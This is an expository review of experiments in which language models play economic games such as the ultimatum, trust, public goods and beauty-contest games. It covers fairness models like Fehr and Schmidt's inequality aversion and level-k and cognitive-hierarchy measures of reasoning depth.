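# Strategic reasoning and fairness in language models that play games, divide goods and vote

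## Economic games, equilibrium and fairness

An economic game is a simplified interaction with fixed rules and payoffs, in which what each player earns depends on what the others do. For example, two people might split a sum of money, or four people might each decide how much to pay into a common pot. Psychologists and economists have long used such games to study cooperation, trust and generosity, usually with real money. More recently, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People also ask these models to divide goods and bargain on their behalf, so how a model plays has some practical importance.

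Researchers study whether models treat others more or less fairly as they get better at predicting what others will do, and how people respond to these models. Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by predicting what others will do and how they will react. A player who thinks further ahead may find a selfish move that a naive player misses, or may see that the move will provoke retaliation. Which happens depends a good deal on the game.

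### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory describes a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each assigns to every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation that could come up. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the others do. If every player has one, finding the equilibrium requires no guesses about what other players will do.

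The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) gives a version in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and leaves the other player with 1. Defecting earns 7 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 3 instead of 1 against a defector. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy and mutual defection the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Real players cooperate more than the equilibrium predicts, particularly when they move in turn. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) cites experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously, and second movers very often cooperated in return.

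All such predictions treat money as the payoff. Researchers do this for convenience, but game theory does not require players to be selfish, and a player who likes to see others do well can rationally give money away. As Thielmann and colleagues point out, a departure from the prediction then means either that the player reasoned badly or that the player cares about others. This makes a language model's choices hard to interpret, because a model that cooperates may have missed the selfish move or may have found it and rejected it, and the choice is the same in both cases.

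### Dividing a sum of money

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player. The recipient cannot react, so the dictator does not need to predict anyone's behaviour. A selfish dictator gives nothing. Thielmann and colleagues report that human dictators give about 30% on average. Roughly a third keep everything, a third give some but less than half, and a third give half or more. Giving drops substantially, but not to zero, when dictators have had to earn the money first.

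The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the sum to a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Theorists solve games of this kind by backward induction, starting from the last move. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer, foreseeing this, offers the smallest possible unit. This result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every later point in the game, which rules out empty threats. People play differently. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers in individual experiments ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan. Responders hardly ever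 reject offers of 40% or more and almost always reject offers below 10%.

People offer more when the recipient can reject the offer. This is probably because offers in the ultimatum game reflect both some taste for fairness and a fear of rejection, while giving in the dictator game reflects only the taste for fairness.

The trust game involves risk as well as generosity. A trustor sends any part of a sum to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much or as little as they like. By backward induction, a selfish trustee returns nothing, so the trustor sends nothing. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Typically, trustors send half of what they have and trustees return 37% of the tripled amount. A trustor who starts with 10 would therefore send 5, which becomes 15, and get back about 5.5, roughly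 breaking even. Johnson and Mislin also found that the amount sent depends on whether the counterpart is simulated, so these averages may not hold for people who face a machine.

### Paying into a common pot

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Suppose four players each start with 100 units and decide how much to contribute to a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed.

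- If all four give everything, the pot of 400 becomes 800 and each player ends with 200.
- If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of 300 becomes 600. Everyone receives 150, and the free-rider, who still holds the original 100, ends with 250.
- If nobody gives, each player ends with 100.

Players get back half of every unit they contribute, whatever the others do, so a selfish player's dominant strategy is to contribute nothing. But each unit contributed raises the group's total holdings by one unit, so the group does best when everyone contributes everything.

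In this game, people move much closer to the selfish prediction as the rounds go on. Fehr and Schmidt collected experiments with 1,042 participants who played repeated rounds, and looked only at the last round, when giving can no longer encourage others to contribute later. In that round, 73% of participants gave nothing. Contributions are much higher if players can pay to fine one another after seeing who gave what. In one such experiment, roughly 80% contributed their full amount in the final round, although the same people had mostly given little or nothing when they played without fines. The standard theory wrongly predicts that fines will make no difference, because selfish players would never pay to punish anyone in a last round.

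### Guessing what others will guess

In the beauty contest, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to some fraction of the average, often two-thirds. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed about 67, and there is no point in choosing a higher number. But if nobody goes above 67, the target cannot exceed about 44, and the same reasoning repeats until it stops at zero, the only equilibrium.

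People stop well before that. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player version, and their average choice against other students was 29. Researchers often describe such limited foresight as level-k reasoning, in which a level-k player best-responds to players one level below.

With three or more players, zero is also not always a good choice. Against opponents who pick 10 and 50, a player at 0 loses to the one at 10, while a player at 12 would have won. Doing well means judging how far the others will think, so a player that has only learned the textbook answer may lose. Zero is weakly dominant (never worse than another number, and sometimes better) only with two players, because the lower of two numbers always wins. Yet only six of the 72 students chose zero in both of the two-player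 versions they played. The prize is fixed and is shared only in a tie, so the contest measures strategic reasoning and very little fairness, while the dictator game does nearly the reverse.

### A formula for the dislike of inequality

Economists use the term social preferences for a player's concern with what others receive as well as with their own payoff. The formula that Fehr and Schmidt proposed for two players is probably the simplest useful version:

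U = own payoff − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0)

U is the player's satisfaction, a measures how much the player minds being behind, and b measures how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a is at least as large as b, and that b lies between 0 and 1, since at b = 1 a player would throw away a unit of money just to shrink their own lead. With more than two players, each term uses the average gap across the other players.

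If a responder in the ultimatum game accepts an offer of 2 out of 10, the proposer keeps 8, a gap of 6. Rejecting is worth 0 because both players then get nothing. If a = 0.5, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the responder rejects. If a = 0.25, accepting is worth 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.5, so the responder accepts. At a = 1/3 the responder is indifferent. In general, a responder rejects any share below a/(1 + 2a), which rises towards one half as a grows but never reaches it.

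The proposer's behaviour matters more for the question about reasoning. To match the rejections seen in experiments, Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30% of people accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter, 30% on at least a third and 10% on at least four-ninths. If a completely selfish proposer faces a random member of this population, an offer of a quarter succeeds 60% of the time and earns the proposer 0.45 of the sum on average. An offer of a third succeeds 90% of the time and earns 0.60, while four-ninths always succeeds but earns only 0.56. The selfish proposer therefore does best by offering a third, which looks fairly generous, but would give nothing in the dictator game. Better strategic reasoning could thus make a selfish player's ultimatum offers more generous without any change in its preferences.

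In the public goods example, the formula works in the opposite direction. When everyone else contributes, a free-rider earns 250 and is 100 ahead of each of the others, for a utility of 250 − 100b, compared with 200 for contributing. Free-riding is therefore better unless b is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt show that, in a group of four with these returns, a single player below 0.5 makes universal free-riding the only equilibrium, because the others would mind being taken advantage of. They put 40% of people above 0.5, so the chance that all four members of a random group are above it is under 3%. This fits the collapse of contributions fairly well, though it is slightly too pessimistic.

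The formula predicts dictators' choices less well. Each unit given lowers the dictator's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so a dictator with b above 0.5 should give half and one with b below 0.5 should give nothing. The formula does not predict the third of dictators who give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that some people's dislike of being ahead is not linear. They also leave intentions out of the formula for simplicity. A person may resent the unkindness of a low offer as much as the lost money, and it is not obvious how that carries over to an offer from a machine.

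### Putting a game to a language model

In their survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers usually turn a game into a prompt in ordinary language. The prompt sets out the rules, the payoffs and the model's role, and typically asks for an answer in a fixed form, such as a number or a single letter. A program then extracts the choice from the reply. Researchers usually repeat this many times, since a model generates text partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. They can then compare the distribution of choices with human results, although a hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred people answering once. Human experiments also use real money so that appearing generous costs participants something, whereas models are not paid and their earnings are usually only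 text in the prompt.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. A natural way to test whether more strategic reasoning goes with less fairness is to have a reasoning model and an ordinary one play the same game, though the two may also differ in other ways.

### What fairness can mean, and for whom a model acts

Researchers use the word "fair" in three senses, and something can be fair in one sense but not another. The word can describe a player's preferences, as the numbers a and b do. It can also describe an allocation or a voting rule, regardless of who produced it or why. This usage belongs to social choice, the theory of turning many people's preferences into one decision or allocation. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own, and a voting rule can be judged by whether it rewards strategic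 misreporting, which means stating false preferences to get a better outcome. Finally, fairness can mean equal treatment of groups, such as a model making the same offer to a man and to a woman in the same position. A dictator who keeps everything regardless of who the recipient is treats groups equally without caring about anyone else. A proposer who offers half only for fear of rejection produces an equal allocation from selfish preferences.

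It also matters whose money is at stake. A model acts as a planner when it divides something among other people and gets no share, so self-interest cannot explain an unequal division. It acts as a player when it plays for itself, as in most experiments that use the classic games. It acts as a delegate when it decides for a user. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied delegation by asking people how appropriate various splits of £10 would be if a person had left the decision to a model. A delegate that gives half to the other side gives away its user's money, which the user may not consider fair.

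## The first experiments with language models as players

Researchers first gave economic games to language models to learn about people. Experiments with human participants are slow and expensive, and a model trained on a large amount of human writing might answer roughly as people do. Other researchers were more interested in the models themselves, because people were starting to use them as assistants that might one day bargain or make choices for their users. Several early papers pursue both aims, although a result that helps with one can be a problem for the other.

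### Models as simulated people

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed a method called a Turing experiment. A model has to reproduce the results of a whole study by simulating many different participants, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a machine has to pass for one person.

Aher and colleagues used the ultimatum game, with $10 to divide, in one of their studies. Each prompt named a proposer and a responder, such as Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang, stated the offer, and stopped before the responder's decision. They measured how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject", and repeated this for every whole-dollar offer and for 10,000 pairs of names. The smallest model accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. The largest model in this study, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, almost always accepted half or more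 and rarely accepted $1 or nothing, much as people do.

The names also affected whether players accepted an offer. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Some human experiments find a gap in this direction and others do not, so the model may have reproduced a stereotype instead of real behaviour.

In another study, Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants general-knowledge questions. People's answers to such questions vary widely, but most participants simulated by newer models gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium (660°C). More capable models can therefore be worse at imitating people. Aher and colleagues call these overly accurate answers "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that they come from training models to be truthful.

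Economists often imagine a perfectly rational person, *Homo economicus*, give this person resources and preferences, and deduce what the person would do. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, suggest that economists could give a language model, or "*Homo silicus*", resources and preferences too, and then simulate its behavior instead of deducing it. The first version of the paper used GPT-3, and a revision from February 2026 uses dozens of newer models.

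One of the experiments repeats dictator games in which the dictator picks between two fixed allocations. In one game, 52% of the human participants chose 400 for each player over an option with a larger total. Horton and colleagues told some copies of each model to care only about fairness, others only about the total payoff, and others only about their own payoff. The copies nearly always chose accordingly. Without such an instruction, the models' choices differed a lot from people's and from one another's. Llama 3 70B leaned towards selfish choices, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total.

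Horton and colleagues then looked for the blend of copies that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o this was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. When they tried the blends on more complicated two-stage games that they had not used for the fitting, the average squared error across the models fell by about half, from 0.182 to 0.094. This improvement required human data from closely related games.

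Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) tried a different remedy by having separate copies of a model play the two sides in simulated ultimatum games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) cites their finding that the separate copies were accurate 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a single model.

### Cooperation, assigned traits and context

Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, tested what preferences GPT-3.5 shows when nobody assigns it any. In the dictator game, it leaned towards fair splits even more than people do. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people, according to figures Teo quotes. The human figure comes from earlier laboratory experiments, so differences in instructions or stakes may explain part of the gap.

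Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 play each other for five rounds, with 100 runs for each pairing. The prompts told every copy to pretend to be a human who thinks strategically and maximises payoffs, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". In the ultimatum game, fair proposers offered about 40 out of 100 and selfish ones about 30. In the prisoner's dilemma, two fair copies cooperated 99% of the time and two selfish copies 9%. Mixed pairs cooperated only 19% of the time, because a fair copy almost never cooperated again right after its partner had exploited it.

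Guo also asked for a short explanation before each choice. More than 95% of the explanations for cooperating in the first four rounds mentioned encouraging the partner to cooperate later, and fewer than 20% showed concern for the partner's payoff. Yet fair pairs mostly kept cooperating in the last round, when there was no later round to influence. Guo attributes some of this cooperation to a mistake, as some replies assumed that defecting could provoke the partner to defect in the same round. Cooperation based on that mistake is weak evidence of social preferences. However, the explanations are themselves generated text and may not describe what produced the choices.

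Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, tested whether models respond to the payoffs or to the story around them. They combined four games with five settings, including a business meeting, a diplomatic negotiation and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. The games were:

- the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always better for the individual
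- snowdrift, where the best choice is the opposite of the other player's
- the stag hunt, where the best choice is the same as the other player's
- the prisoner's delight, where cooperation is always better for the individual.

GPT-3.5 mostly defected in all four games, and the setting affected its choices more than the game did. It often defected even in the prisoner's delight, where this hurts both players. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs, but it sorted the games into just two groups. It defected in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, where the highest payoff goes to a lone defector, and cooperated in the other two, where the highest payoff comes from mutual cooperation. A player who looked only for the highest payoff would make the same choices. Llama 2 distinguished the games more finely than GPT-4 did, but the setting also affected its choices more. All three models cooperated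 more when the setting was a chat between friends.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Brookins and DeBacker, who found that GPT-3.5 mostly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's play, so neither figure should count as GPT-3.5's general cooperation rate.

### GPT-4 compared with 88,595 people

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had by far the largest human sample, with records of 88,595 people. Most were college and high school students, and all had played on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same instructions as the human players and played each role 30 times, though without real money. The games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma, and a risk game in which a player opens boxes that may hide a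 bomb.

Mei and colleagues compared each chatbot with students by drawing one choice at random from the chatbot and one from a student. The choice that was more common among students won. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 91.7% of the time and students 45.1%. Because students defected slightly more often than they cooperated, GPT-4 could win only when it defected and the student cooperated, which happens in about 4% of draws (0.083 × 0.451). It lost 50% of the draws and tied the rest. Across all the games and roles, however, GPT-4 won 45% of the draws on average and lost 31%, while GPT-3.5 won 30% and lost 45%. Mei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 passes the test and GPT-3.5 fails it.

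The test is lenient in that it rewards typical choices. As Mei and colleagues acknowledge, a program that always made the most common human choice would never lose, although no real population behaves so uniformly. GPT-4 was fairly close to such a program. It split the money equally every time it played the dictator or made an offer in the ultimatum game. Neither chatbot ever kept everything as dictator, returned nothing in the trust game or contributed nothing to the common pot, while a significant share of students did each of these. Some of this uniformity is to be expected from repeated runs of a single model.

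GPT-4 was also generous as a responder in the ultimatum game. Its most common answer was that it would accept as little as $1 out of $100, but fewer than a fifth of students would accept so little. A player who gives half as a dictator but accepts $1 as a responder must mind being ahead quite strongly and can hardly mind being behind at all. This does not fit Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. However, GPT-4's answers had a second peak at $50.

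Mei and colleagues summarise the chatbots' preferences with a simpler formula:

U = w × own payoff + (1 − w) × partner's payoff

A selfish player has w = 1, and a player who wants the largest total has w = 0.5. The best fit across all games was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for students, but it varied between games and was 1 in the ultimatum game. The formula also cannot explain the equal splits in the dictator game, where the total is fixed and a player with w = 0.5 would be indifferent to how it is divided. Mei and colleagues therefore also fitted a version that uses the square roots of the payoffs, which favours equal divisions. With this version, students came out as more selfish and differed more clearly from the chatbots.

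GPT-4 switched to defection in every session where it cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and its partner defected. The chatbots often returned to cooperation later, even when their partner kept defecting.

### Repeated games with two choices

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, studied how models adapt to a partner in 2 × 2 games, where two players have two options each. Five models played every type of game in six families, with each other and with copies of themselves, for ten rounds at a time. The prompts labelled the options with neutral letters and listed all previous choices and scores, and the models answered with a single letter.

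Akata and colleagues divided each model's score by the highest score it could have earned if both players had acted only to benefit that model. The table shows the results for three of the five models.

| Family | Typical feature | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | Both players can get their best outcome together | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defection pays individually but hurts both | 0.731 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
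| Unfair | One player can always win by playing well | 0.641 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | No pair of fixed choices is stable | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.806 |
| Biased | Players gain by matching but prefer different matches | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Second best | Both do better by accepting their second-best outcome | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.763 |

The scores are better for comparing models within one family of games than for comparing families of games. Both players can score 1 in a win–win game but not in a biased game, because one player's favourite match is the other's second choice. Some of the difference between the rows therefore comes from the payoffs rather than the quality of play. To see what the models were doing, Akata and colleagues looked closely at one game that the models played well and one that they played badly.

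In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating. Against a simple program that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round. It earned nothing in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. It would have earned only 72 if it had gone back to cooperating in the second round, but the two players' joint total would have been 154 instead of 100. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected from the start. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again.

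The Battle of the Sexes is a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same activity, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve the repeated game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time. The players therefore matched in only five of the ten rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points. Taking turns would have given each player 85.

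GPT-4 stuck to one option in both games. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma because, in a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the partner does, so a player doesn't need to predict the partner's move. It failed in the Battle of the Sexes, where the best choice depends on what the partner is about to do. A high score in the prisoner's dilemma family is therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning. It is also weak evidence of good behaviour, because with the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates cannot score more than 0.8, and anyone who scores higher must have defected against a cooperating partner at least some of the time.

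GPT-4 had noticed the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the alternating partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards. As an outside observer of the same game, it was correct from the third round. They therefore had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a technique they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this change, GPT-4 took turns from the fifth round. This probably worked because a model's earlier output becomes part of the text it works from, so the prediction was available when GPT-4 made its choice. In the original set-up, it had to choose immediately.

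The technique also helped with human partners. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people to play both games, told them they might face a person or an artificial agent, and paired them all with GPT-4. Those who faced the version that predicted its partner's move before choosing its own coordinated more often and earned more in the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly and scores did not change noticeably. Participants were also more likely to believe this version was human.

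### Simulating people and predicting agents

Some researchers use models as stand-ins for people, so they want a model to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes, selfishness and disagreements. Horton and colleagues have this aim, and say explicitly that they do not study models for their own sake. Others want to predict how AI agents will behave, so they need to know what a particular model will do in a particular role. For them, human results are only a point of comparison, and a model that plays nothing like a person is not a failure. Akata and colleagues mostly have this second aim, while Mei and colleagues address both.

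GPT-4's equal splits illustrate the difference. A simulation in which every dictator gives half is useless for studying human dictators, since it leaves out the third who keep everything, but the same uniformity makes GPT-4 very easy to predict. Its high rate of cooperation is also misleading about people, but may be welcome in an assistant. The University of Michigan, where two of the researchers work, publicised the study by Mei and colleagues. It suggested that the chatbots' cooperative tendency could increase trust in them for negotiation and dispute resolution, and that their narrow range of preferences limits their use in product design and policymaking.

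Aher and colleagues found a gap between men and women. If people really behave this way, a faithful simulation should include the gap. But a model that answers offers for its users would then settle for less or hold out for more depending on someone's title. Aher and colleagues recognise this tension, and note that a model without any gender differences could not simulate those that psychologists have observed.

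Familiarity with the games is a problem for both aims. Models were almost certainly trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, so a human-like result may just reproduce published findings, and a good strategy may come from a textbook. Horton and colleagues reply that simple recall cannot be the whole explanation, because models without assigned preferences chose quite differently from the participants in a well-known published experiment.

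Teo argues that recall makes models poor stand-ins for people in strategic games. According to Teo, people approximate a game's solution with limited mental resources and deviate from it in systematic ways, while models retrieve the textbook solution and show no such deviations. The argument fits some results, such as choices in the beauty contest that are closer to equilibrium than people's, but not GPT-4's equal splits in the dictator game, which are far from the selfish textbook solution. Training that rewards helpful and agreeable answers seems a more likely source of that generosity.

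### Which early findings have not lasted

The early impression that language models are more generous and cooperative than people came largely from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and not all later models share this tendency. In the revised paper by Horton and colleagues, Llama 3 70B leaned towards selfishness. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma run by Fontana and colleagues (2024, summarised by Teo), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, but Llama 3 cooperated less.

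Aher and colleagues had also found that larger models imitated responders in the ultimatum game more faithfully. But Kitadai and colleagues (2024), also cited by Teo, later found that models with stronger reasoning played the game closer to the theoretical solution and less like people.

The claim that GPT-4 passes for a human player also does not seem to extend to models in general. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, models played cooperation games in one-shot encounters and on fixed networks, where they met the same neighbours repeatedly. Repeated contact can make cooperation worthwhile, but the models did not distinguish between the two settings. They responded less than people do to what others did, and often fell into a two-round cycle. The paper concludes that more optimistic results "don't generalize".

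Akata and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might be unable to reason backwards from the end of a game, because it did not change its play in the last round. But shallow reasoning is not a fixed limit of language models. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most of the models tested reasoned less deeply than people, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reasoned more deeply. Reasoning models may also avoid the failure to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes, since they can predict the other player's move before they choose, without being asked to.

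## How depth of strategic reasoning is measured

Researchers can compare how deeply models reason by measuring how far each model's choices are from the equilibrium. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* that most earlier evaluations of language models relied on this distance. But in games such as the beauty contest, an equilibrium move can lose when the other players don't play the equilibrium.

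In one well-known beauty contest, students who tried to guess two-thirds of the group's average guessed 36.7 on average. Someone who joined 17 such students would have to guess about 24 to hit the target. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, described this contest to several models. Llama 4 Maverick guessed 2.8 on average, close to the equilibrium of zero, but GPT-4o mini's average guess of 22.2 was much closer to the number that would have won.

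Distance from equilibrium also can't distinguish a model that recalls the equilibrium from one that calculates it, or a model that deviates out of generosity from one that reasons poorly. The measure makes most sense in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, although it may not fully exploit a weak one.

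### Counting steps of reasoning

In the level-k model, a player's level is the number of steps of reasoning they take about what the others will do. A level-0 player doesn't consider the others. In the beauty contest, researchers usually assume that such players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects this and chooses two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to choose 33.3 and so chooses 22.2. Level 3 gives 14.8 and level 4 gives 9.9. A level-k player chooses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches zero as k increases but never reaches it.

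A player's level depends on their beliefs about others as well as on their ability. A game theorist who expects everyone else to guess 33 will choose 22 and count as level 2, even if they could reason many steps further.

It is also rather implausible that everyone else is exactly one level lower. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

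f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average level. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. A level-2 player considers only the two levels below and rescales their shares to 40% and 60%. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses 26.7. A level-3 player chooses 23.9. Guesses fall more slowly with each level than in the level-k model because even higher-level players expect some others to be naive.

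### Allowing for mistakes

Both models predict a single choice at each level, but people and language models are less consistent. Quantal response models assume that players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. The probability of choosing an action with expected payoff U is proportional to exp(λU), where λ (lambda) measures precision.

Suppose one action is worth 3 and another 2. At λ = 0, the player chooses at random. At λ = 1, the player takes the better action 73% of the time, and at λ = 3, 95% of the time. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If the payoffs were 30 and 20, a player with λ = 1 would almost never make a mistake. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this noisy way to the others' actual, equally noisy behaviour.

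Truncated quantal response equilibrium combines this idea with the cognitive hierarchy. The levels again follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and each player bases their expectations on the levels below. A level-k player chooses with precision λ_k = γ × k, so players at higher levels think further ahead and make fewer mistakes. The number γ (gamma) adjusts for context, including the size of the payoffs and how hard the game is.

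For example, suppose that one of two actions is always worth 1 more than the other, and that γ = 1. Level-0 players choose the better action 50% of the time, level-1 players 73%, level-2 players 88% and level-3 players 95%. If τ is 1.5, the average over all levels is 76%.

Researchers estimate τ and γ from observed choices by maximum likelihood. For each pair of values, they multiply the number of times the model chose each action by the logarithm of that action's predicted probability, and add the products. They then use a computer to search for the pair with the highest total. If a language model chose the better action in 27 of 30 runs, the values above would score −11.7, while a pair that gives that action a 90% probability would score −9.8 and so fit better.

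However, a single percentage cannot determine both τ and γ, because different pairs of values can fit it equally well. In the example, τ = 0.74 with a very large γ also predicts 76%, because then everyone above level 0 always chooses correctly. Games with more actions, or with different payoffs for the two players, provide more information.

### Twenty-two models in thirteen games

Jia and colleagues estimated τ separately for 22 models in each of 13 games, with 30 runs per game. The prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff and to reply with only the number of a row or column. The restriction on replies probably put standard models at a disadvantage, since reasoning models could still work through the problem before replying.

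The table gives τ for five of the models in the basic versions of five games. In the sequential game, one player moves first, and in the signalling game, the two players have different information about the payoffs.

| Game | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Granite 3.1 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 4.74 | 1.31 | 0.08 | 1.54 | 1.10 |
| Stag hunt | 2.80 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 0.60 | 3.40 |
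| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.14 | 3.35 | 2.72 | 1.67 | 3.90 |
| Sequential | 2.85 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.56 |
| Signalling | 3.98 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.59 | 2.83 |

The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. Counting ties, o3-mini had the highest estimate of τ in seven of the 13 games. But Granite 3.1 MoE, which has only about 3 billion parameters, had the highest of all 22 models in the basic prisoner's dilemma. A model's τ in one game doesn't reliably predict its τ in another. DeepSeek-R1's estimates, for example, ranged from almost zero to above four.

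The prisoner's dilemma figures also mix reasoning with preferences. Players at every level above 0 lean towards defection, so a model that often cooperates gets a low depth estimate. By the formula, a τ of 0.14 means that o1 defected in at most about 57% of runs. Given its results elsewhere, o1 could probably find the dominant strategy, so it may have cooperated despite the instruction to maximise its payoff. Testing whether deeper reasoning makes models less generous would require experiments that separate reasoning from preferences.

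Some of the highest estimates are also hard to interpret. In one game with uncertain payoffs, six models from several developers all had a τ of exactly 4.225. They probably chose the best action every time, in which case the game was too easy to show how far they could reason.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, had mixed effects. It raised Claude 3 Opus's estimated reasoning depth from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic stag hunt. Estimates rose more often where they had started low. Jia and colleagues suggest that the technique helps weak reasoners and can distract strong ones. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since an estimate that is low partly by bad luck tends to be higher the next time.

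### When the prompt describes a person

Jia and colleagues also added a description of a person to the prompt, including sex, age, education, religion and political allegiance. They asked the model to consider how someone with these characteristics makes decisions, and estimated how much each characteristic shifted τ. For GPT-4o, describing a woman instead of a man raised τ by 0.27. For DeepSeek-R1, describing a homosexual instead of a heterosexual person raised it by 0.30. Other differences appeared with chain-of-thought prompting. For example, Gemma 2's τ was 0.41 lower for a Trump supporter than for a lifelong Democrat.

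Many of these shifts may be due to chance. Testing 22 characteristics on 22 models without the added chain-of-thought prompt gave 484 comparisons. About 30 of these were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 24.

If some of the shifts are real, they raise a different fairness problem from selfish division of money. A model could be equally generous to everyone and still play better for some users than for others. For example, an assistant that knows its user's religion might anticipate fewer of the other side's moves in a negotiation and get that user a worse deal. A higher average τ would not remove that gap. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the models were imitating a type of person rather than acting for one. A model could hold stereotypes about how a group thinks without serving its members any worse.

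### Standard models and reasoning models

In the October 2025 revision of *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee compared three standard models with three reasoning models. They collected 100 independent answers per model in several versions of the beauty contest and also used two less familiar games.

In the guessing game, two players have different ranges and targets. For example, one player chooses from 100 to 900 and aims for half of the other's guess, while the other chooses from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times the first player's guess. Level-0 players average 500 in the first range and 300 in the second, so at level 1 the first player guesses 150 and the second guesses 500, the top of the range. At level 2, they guess 250 and 225. Guesses can rise or fall from one level to the next, so a player cannot do well just by choosing ever lower numbers.

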